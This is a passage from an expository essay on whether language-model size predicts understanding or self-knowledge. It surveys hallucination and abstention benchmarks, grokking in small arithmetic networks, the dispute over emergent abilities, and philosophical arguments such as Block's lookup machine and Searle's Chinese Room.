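index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is thus the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. In the example above, the first model has a hallucination rate of 83% and an index of −10, and the second has a rate of 25% and an index of +25.

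The table lists models from the launch in November 2025 and two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Values marked "≈" are calculated from the published ones using the formulas. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Index |
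|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | launch | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | launch | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | launch | 16% | ≈22% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index because it guessed much less. A year later, much stronger models show the same split between accuracy and knowing when not to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but when it doesn't get the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three instead of declining to answer.

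Artificial Analysis recorded a rise in the highest accuracy on the original questions from 39% at launch to 57% in April 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience* page showed 67% by September. The best index score rose from 4.8 to 44.

Neither measure tests self-knowledge alone. A model that declined every question would get an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The hallucination rate is even easier to lower by declining questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. It may recognise nearly every gap in its knowledge, or it may decline nearly every question, and its hallucination rate would be low in either case. The second explanation is more likely, because such a small model would know few of the answers.

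Jackson and colleagues found that, among open-weight models at launch, accuracy rose clearly with parameter count but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Some small models, such as NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, had a better index than models of similar or larger size.

### Does self-knowledge come from training instead?

If size gave models knowledge and training gave them the ability to recognize what they know, that ability would be a good example of something awareness-like that parameter count misses.

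Several comparisons at fixed size support this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) measured how well two models with 14 billion parameters each could tell which questions they could answer. On a scale where zero means no ability to tell, Qwen1.5 scored 0.21 and the later Qwen2.5 scored 0.90. Extra training aimed at self-knowledge improved both. It raised Qwen2.5's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, from 71% to 77%. But the training also made the models more accurate, so it did not change self-knowledge alone.

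*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) has a better control. It derived a signal of doubt from each model without labelled answers, then trained the model to abstain where doubt was high. Hallucination fell, and the models avoided about seven errors for every right answer they gave up. Extra training on answering the same doubtful questions didn't have this effect, so more practice doesn't explain the improvement. However, that control used only 250 questions and a crude grading method.

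Training can also make abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gave 20 models questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science.

But there is evidence that size helps. Kadavath and colleagues found better calibration in their larger models. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that studies generally find self-monitoring improves with size, but cautions that these studies mostly cover models below 9 billion parameters or commercial models of unknown size. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about what a robot sees, and found that larger models were better at abstaining than smaller ones of the same family. The advantage disappeared in comparisons between families,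 as one would expect if size helps but differences in training have a larger effect.

Even within a family the pattern isn't reliable. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) let models withdraw answers they had given, and measured how much more often they withdrew wrong ones than right ones:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.1 points | 22.4 points | 27.7 points |
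| Gemma | 18.3 points | 18.3 points | 16.7 points |
| Qwen | 30.1 points | 21.8 points | 11.2 points |

The Qwen result is weaker than it looks because the largest model was specialised for coding. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) also found no steady rise, in a small test of five GPT models. GPT-4.1-mini diagnosed more accurately than GPT-4.1-nano, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.87. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC, at 0.92. GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

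*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains a difficulty that these comparisons share. A model that is better at a task has better information for judging its own answers, so its confidence will usually separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply, even if it is no better at self-monitoring. This weakens the evidence that larger models are better at self-monitoring, since they are usually more able. It also weakens the comparison of the two Qwen models, because Qwen2.5 is generally the stronger model.

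Good calibration does not show that a model's confidence is based on its own knowledge. The model could have learned from its training text which questions people find hard, and assigned lower confidence to its answers to those. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) argues that large models can be well calibrated overall without their confidence reflecting what each model knows.

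Training may also bring out self-knowledge that a model already has. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models on problems with no solution. The models' internal activity differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet they often answered the unsolvable ones anyway. In such a case, size or earlier training may have supplied the information, but the model had not learned to act on it reliably.

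## Can a network come to understand without growing?

A network can switch from remembering answers to working them out while its parameter count stays the same. The clearest cases come from small networks learning arithmetic. The network first memorises the sums in its training data and gets nearly all the others wrong. After much more training with no apparent change, it starts getting the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

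### The first experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of mathematical operations. One table was division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 at the modulus, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Dividing x by y modulo 97 means finding the number that, when multiplied by y, gives x after wrapping. The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries and had to work out the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

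The network had about 400,000 parameters. It got almost all its training entries right within 1,000 steps. On the half held out from training, it did little better than chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Anyone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. When a network learning to combine permutations trained on roughly a quarter of the table, removing another 1% of the training data raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. On some operations, the networks never generalised. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

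Power and colleagues also plotted the output layer of a network that had learned modular addition, and found the numbers arranged in a circle.

### How one network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800. The network's dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters.

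The trained network treats addition as rotation:

1. It turns each input number into an angle, w × a for the first and w × b for the second, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k sets how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes.
2. It combines the two angles with the school identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
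3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main network), which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies, and adds up the scores.

The method is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2, and let each step be a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. Then 5 becomes 257.1°, with cosine −0.2225 and sine −0.9749, and 4 becomes 205.7°, with cosine −0.9010 and sine −0.4339. The identities give

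cos = (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = −0.2225

sin = (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.9749

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, or two sevenths of a turn, so the answer is 2. The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. The candidate answers then score as follows, with a second frequency of two sevenths of a turn per step added in:

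| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Second frequency | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers, because any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, nearly tying it with the right answer. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so the right answer pulls clearly ahead when the network adds the scores.

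The evidence that the network works this way is unusually strong. Of the 512 units in its middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing those units with their formulas left accuracy unchanged. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything from the output except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the key frequencies' sines and cosines, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

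### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they looked for it in earlier snapshots of the network using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed. It stays low if the network has memorised those sums and rises as the network comes to rely on rotation.

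| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on other sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary measures barely moved for 8,000 epochs while the network built its method, and jumped only when the network dropped its memorised answers. The cause appears to be weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every parameter slightly. Once the rotation method works, weight decay favours it because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

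### A lookup or a rule

The network has the same 227,000 parameters at epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, and it gets essentially all its training sums right at both points. By the later epoch, a rule has in effect replaced a lookup table, or in Beckmann and Queloz's terms, a principle has replaced a collection of facts, and the network can handle sums it wasn't trained on. So two networks of equal size can differ in something that deserves to be called understanding, at least of this one operation.

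A lack of space did not force the network to find the rule either. The answers to all 12,769 sums come to about 87,000 bits, which should fit comfortably in 227,000 parameters at any of the storage rates that researchers have measured. The ablations also show that the network's skill depends on the rule, since removing the key frequencies ruins its performance and removing the rest improves it. This is a small example of capability depending on understanding, though it does not show that capability depends on awareness.

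Other networks have learned the same solution. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does modular addition with pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that transformers learn modular multiplication by turning it into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can therefore multiply by using rotation to add the exponents.

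Findings from these networks may not generalise. The networks learn one operation on a fixed set of symbols, and the main one in Nanda's study trained on the same sums 40,000 times, whereas a language model sees most of its text about once. When the networks had more of the table to train on, the delay disappeared and training and test loss fell together. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), Nanda's networks did not grok at all. Power's million-step run used no weight decay, but the noise from its random training batches may have had a similar effect. The two progress measures also require knowing the finished method in advance, so they can't predict when a jump will come.

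A delayed jump is also not in itself a sign of understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui produced one in linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). Liu, Michaud and Tegmark traced the delay to the overall magnitude of a network's weights in *Omnigrok* (2022), and they could induce grokking on images and text or eliminate it on arithmetic. The case for understanding in Nanda's network rests on the mechanism inside it, which the accuracy curve alone could not reveal.

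### Do language models grok?

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the same pattern in ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed near its final value. They gave each snapshot light post-training so it could follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

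Li and colleagues found no single moment when the whole model began to generalise. The loss on different groups of training text settled at different times, and accuracy on the most similar test questions rose later. The delay was longer for harder material, and mathematics and code needed far more memorised passages than common sense did. They also tracked which experts the model used at each layer. After the loss on a passage had settled, different passages continued to take increasingly similar routes through the network, which suggests that the model was finding shared ways to process them.

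This is suggestive, but the parallel with arithmetic is loose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on a passage it has never seen, so their "memorised" passages include some that the model predicts well by other means. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and a group sorted that way will almost inevitably show a rise at that point. Shared routes are also much weaker evidence than a worked-out method such as rotation.

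Other researchers have studied narrower abilities. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracks when a model starts to prefer grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones, and how its internal representations change around that time. It also cites work from 2025 arguing that models learn to copy repeated text in a grokking-like way, as they develop the components that do the copying. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Abrupt changes therefore seem to occur in language models of fixed size, but none of these studies has reconstructed how a model worked before and after the change as fully as Nanda and colleagues did.

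### Sudden jumps with size

The best-known reports of sudden improvement compare models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the jump came at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing at any size, but PaLM, another Google model, did better at 540 billion parameters. The paper also lists a form of self-knowledge, in which asking a model whether its own proposed answer was true became the better way to measure its confidence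 only at 52 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues' own examples are evidence against a fixed size threshold for such jumps. If size alone produced them, parameter count would matter more than smooth scaling laws suggest. MMLU scores first rose clearly above chance at 175 billion parameters for GPT-3, 280 billion for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training text and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

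Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p).

| Each digit right | Whole answer right | Average wrong digits |
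|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 0.5 |

Per-digit accuracy rises by 20 points from each row to the next, and the average number of mistakes falls by one. Yet exact match, which counts only perfect answers, rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. On a test of 100 sums, the weakest model would most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability. This calculation treats digits as independent, which they aren't, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the approximation reproduces the published curves well.

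"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from the choice of metric, using four models of the GPT-3 family with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong digits turned the jump in arithmetic into a gradual improvement. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, even the smallest model did better than chance when tested on many more questions. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

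Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six BIG-bench tasks, loss improved with size even while the scores of small models stayed near chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it didn't account for when the scores would rise sharply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program that is nearly right may still fail, and that researchers may find the smooth metric only after they have seen the jump. Someone forecasting what the next model can do still has to anticipate jumps in useful performance, even if another metric would have shown smooth improvement.

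### Loss as the better predictor

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined whether size still predicts a model's abilities once its loss is known. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same text, and tested snapshots of each on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. Snapshots with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the model's size. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training text, showed the same relationship between loss and score.

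On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. So Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that appears in models with lower loss and is absent in models with higher loss.

A threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model in a family trains on the same amount of text, larger models have lower loss, and the ability appears at the size where loss reaches the threshold. Training on more text lowers that size. By Hoffmann's formula, with its published constants, a model trained on 100 billion tokens would need about 9 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2, while one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 1 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because a loss of 2.2 doesn't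 mean the same thing on different collections of text.

The threshold also appeared with other metrics. On the exam questions, the probability that models gave to the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same loss. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this wasn't progress on the task. The score adds up squared errors over the four options, and lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. The models did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below the threshold.

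These results are the most direct evidence that size affects performance on such tests mainly through its effect on loss. Du and colleagues found the same trend in published results for the LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, except during an early stretch of the largest model's training. But loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, so the comparison works only among models that share both. Du and colleagues also cite findings by Tay and colleagues that architecture can make models with equal loss perform differently after further training on a specific task. In Nanda's arithmetic network, loss on the training sums stayed low and flat while a rule was replacing a lookup table.

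### Where the dispute stands

The choice of metric explains only some reported jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears with a different metric, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately. It also recommends checking whether a change of mechanism produced the jump.

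*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that size alone may be a poor guide to when a jump occurs, because two networks of the same size can apparently end up on different sides of it by luck. It compared networks whose training differed only in the random seed, which sets things such as the starting values of the parameters. On an addition task that tested them on unfamiliar lengths, their results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained under a continuous metric based on each network's worst loss on any single token.

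When Nanda's network grokked, its test loss dropped suddenly. Test loss is a continuous metric, so the scoring didn't create the jump. But the network had been forming the method behind the jump for thousands of epochs, so it wasn't a sudden insight either. For most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed, researchers don't know the method well enough to tell whether something similar happened. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the link between jumps in behaviour and changes in mechanism as an open problem.

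## Could a system perform well without understanding or consciousness?

In principle, a system could hold a perfect conversation by looking up every reply in a list. Nobody could build such a system, because the list would not fit in the universe. A language model with a trillion parameters is far too small to work that way, so it must produce many of its answers by some other method. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether that method can amount to understanding, and about whether understanding requires consciousness.

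### Block's lookup machine

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacks an improved version of the idea behind the test, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks whatever. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, and not being cleverer than someone else. His argument has six steps:

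1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could list every such conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible. The team might, for instance, always answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine could use the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.
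4. The machine therefore has the capacity to respond sensibly to anything the judge might type.
5. But it has "the intelligence of a toaster". It only matches strings, and the team thought of every clever remark it makes.
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its responses.

Block denies that step 5 applies to every machine that people design. If designers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is. By contrast, when the lookup machine makes a pun, it is one that a member of the team already thought of. A language model falls between these cases, since it learns from human text but also writes sentences that appear nowhere in that text. Block adds in a note that the real problem with the lookup machine is how elementary its processing is, not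 that people wrote its answers. An identical machine that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes step 5. Programmers often speed up a program by working out its answers in advance and storing them. Suppose an automatic procedure turned a program that modelled a human mind into a table that gave the same replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, one can't simply rule out that the table has them too. He says people find the table obviously stupid because they look only at the small program that searches it.

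This shows that a table need not record the thoughts of a team of people. It is less convincing as a defence of the table's intelligence, because each reply takes only one retrieval. Any thinking that went on seems to belong more naturally to the procedure that worked out all the replies beforehand. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with Block on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

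### How big the table would be

Suppose the judge uses a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an exchange is 100 words long. The table needs an entry for each of the 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible sequences. A large language model has roughly 10¹² parameters. Even if each parameter could hold a whole entry, the model could only store a table for three-word inputs, since 10,000³ is 10¹².

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a table that covers only sensible English would need fewer than 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that English carries about 5 bits of information per word, which is equivalent to choosing each word from about 32 equally likely ones. On that assumption, there are about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰, likely sequences of 100 words, and a table with 10¹² entries could cover sequences of only eight words.

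A full test would need a far larger table. McDermott allows the judge up to 85 words a turn, drawn from 10,000 common words plus a few invented ones and some punctuation. He calculates that this gives about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. Over 50 turns, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of inputs (he gives a slightly lower figure). The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any known particle.

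Block estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for a one-hour test. He suggests that the machine might still be possible, for instance if matter in some part of the universe is infinitely divisible, or if the machine used a small vocabulary and had to converse only as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. But his argument doesn't require that the machine could be built, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a conceivable machine is enough for a counterexample. That seems right as an objection to the definition, but it gives no reason to suspect that a real machine which converses well is looking up its replies.

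Shieber worked out how long a lookup machine could last if it had to obey the laws of physics. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, a conversation carries 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times every second. If a machine needs at least one bit of storage for each of them, the longest test it can pass is

seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

Packing one bit into every cubic Planck length gives a limit of about 27 seconds. Adding more storage would not help, because even at the speed of light, signals from the extra part would arrive too late. With a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last 5.6 seconds of conversation, or about 19 words. So a long conversation provides evidence about what goes on inside a machine. Shieber therefore argues that a Turing test can reveal the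 extra conditions its critics say intelligence requires.

### Compression as understanding

If a system answers far more questions than it could store answers to, it must work the answers out from something shorter, which means it has compressed them. McDermott reports that in the late 1990s Dowe and Hajek proposed adding a compression requirement to the Turing test by requiring the program to be of reasonable size. Some people hold that compression is itself a kind of understanding, because the way to shorten a long list of facts is to find the rule that generates them. This resembles what Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding.

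The idea fits language models well because prediction and compression are closely related. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, storing a token to which the model gave probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, or 2.8 bits per token. Without a model, storing a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits. A scaling law that predicts lower loss therefore also predicts better compression.

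On this view, if two models do equally well on new questions, there is more reason to think the smaller one understands the subject. Parameter count alone would therefore be a poor guide to understanding. Capability density, which Xiao and colleagues proposed as a measure of capability relative to size, would be a better one.

But the argument works only for questions that are new to the model. People ask many of the same questions over and over, rather than choosing at random from 10¹⁵⁰ possibilities. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 250 gigabytes of facts. Good answers to familiar questions are therefore weak evidence of anything beyond memory.

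A network with enough parameters to memorize the answers can also learn a rule, as Nanda's arithmetic network did, but we could not have known this from its size alone.

Compression doesn't guarantee understanding either. A pocket calculator that accepts numbers of up to eight digits can correctly add any of 10¹⁶ pairs, far more sums than its circuits could store. By the compression standard it should understand addition very well, yet few people would say it understands anything. A defender of the standard could answer that the calculator has only one rule and can't connect it to anything else, such as splitting a bill or noticing that a total looks wrong. That is a good answer, but it makes understanding depend on the connections between rules. Another difference is that engineers found the calculator's rule and built it in, whereas a network that learns a rule from its training data does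 the compressing itself.

Block considers a similar proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that intelligence must avoid an exponential explosion of search. He points out that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion that internal processing matters. He also offers a counterexample, a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. Because it solves the same equations repeatedly, it needs no more equipment to run for a year than for an hour. Block thinks it only mimics the person's thinking. This case is much less clear than that of the lookup table, since a simulation that detailed would reproduce everything the person's brain does. Block says his argument here is incomplete.

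### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) goes further than Block by claiming that no program is enough for understanding. If he is right, this holds however compact the program is and however many parameters it has.

The philosopher John Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although that isn't in the story. The program could draw such conclusions because it contained general information about restaurants.

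Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He then receives a second batch and a third, along with rules in English that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules and some practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then goes:

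1. The man in the room does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The man could follow any other program in the same way, so Searle concludes that no program is enough by itself for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. But he thinks another machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program alone can't supply them.

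According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and his scratch paper, and this whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle also objects, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, that the reply would imply that minds are everywhere. If processing information were enough for having a mind, a stomach might count as having one.

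Searle's first answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand something the person doesn't. This isn't obvious, since a person's immune system can tell one virus from another while the person knows nothing about either. Defenders of the reply say that a man who had memorised the program would likewise contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the Chinese system would know only which squiggle follows which, but that is the point in dispute. His stronger objection is that his opponents credit the system with understanding only because it gives good answers, since whether good answers are enough is also in dispute.

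People's intuitions about the room may also be unreliable. Working out a single token by hand for a dense model with a trillion parameters would take about two trillion multiplications and additions, or more than 60,000 years at one a second. Searle finds it "quite obvious" that he would understand nothing, and no doubt he wouldn't, but it is much less obvious whether a process on that scale could amount to understanding.

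In *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi agree with Searle about his Chinese room but not about language models. They argue that the room fails to understand because its rulebook is too primitive and contains no model of how meanings are related. Schank's programmers wrote their scripts by hand, whereas a language model learns a vast number of relations between concepts from text. This difference is real, but Searle's argument covers every formal program, and they accept that a language model also follows formal rules at the lowest level. To answer him, they also need the premise that rules organised in the right way amount to understanding.

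Other critics accept that symbols mean nothing on their own and try to connect them to the world. In the robot reply, the program runs inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the symbol for "hamburger" has a causal link to hamburgers. The same thought experiment can cover this case. The camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and some of the symbols he handed back would move the robot's arms, but he would not know where the symbols came from or what they did. The robot reply still improves on the original program, because it explains how a symbol could be about one thing and not another. It leaves open whether the robot as a whole would understand, which is the same question the systems reply raises.

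### Form and meaning

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds of a language, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

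The example's prediction about performance now looks wrong, because current language models easily answer questions like this one. They have trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus had heard only two people chatting. The example's claim about meaning is harder to dismiss. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, compares a language model to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A bigger dictionary explains more words, but only in terms of other words.

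Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi answer that text is connected to the world because the people who wrote it had seen bears and handled sticks, and their writing preserves many of the regularities they found. Humans therefore serve as a kind of shared sense organ for a language model. This gives the model only indirect access to the world, but human perception is also indirect, since it depends on eyes and nerves. Similarly, a historian who knows Julius Caesar only from texts still knows things about Caesar. But she has also met people and seen knives, and a model trained on text alone has no such experience. Many newer models train on images as well, which weakens this objection for them.

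Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, uses "semantics" only for relations between a system and the outside world, and counts all relations among a system's own symbols as syntax. By that definition, internal relations cannot be meaning, however rich they are. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi take meaning to consist largely of such relations, so they reach the opposite conclusion.

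In 2021 Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". Rapaport quotes their definition, on which a model stitches together bits of language by probability "but without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" is accurate, because a model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. "Parrot" suggests repetition, but models can't repeat most of their training text because they can store so little of it. The claim that models work without reference to meaning doesn't depend on repetition, though. Rapaport notes that one could describe people just as dismissively by saying that a human brain only fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that those neurons produce meaning. So we can't tell from a low-level description of a system whether it understands.

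Ishita proposes a more demanding condition, that a system must have something at stake. The difference between poison and food matters to a bacterium because it may die if it confuses them. A language model faces no such consequence when it makes something up. Ishita predicts that systems without stakes will reason unreliably, and cites the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer may fail to work out who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Ishita says this seems to happen in models of any size when the facts are invented.

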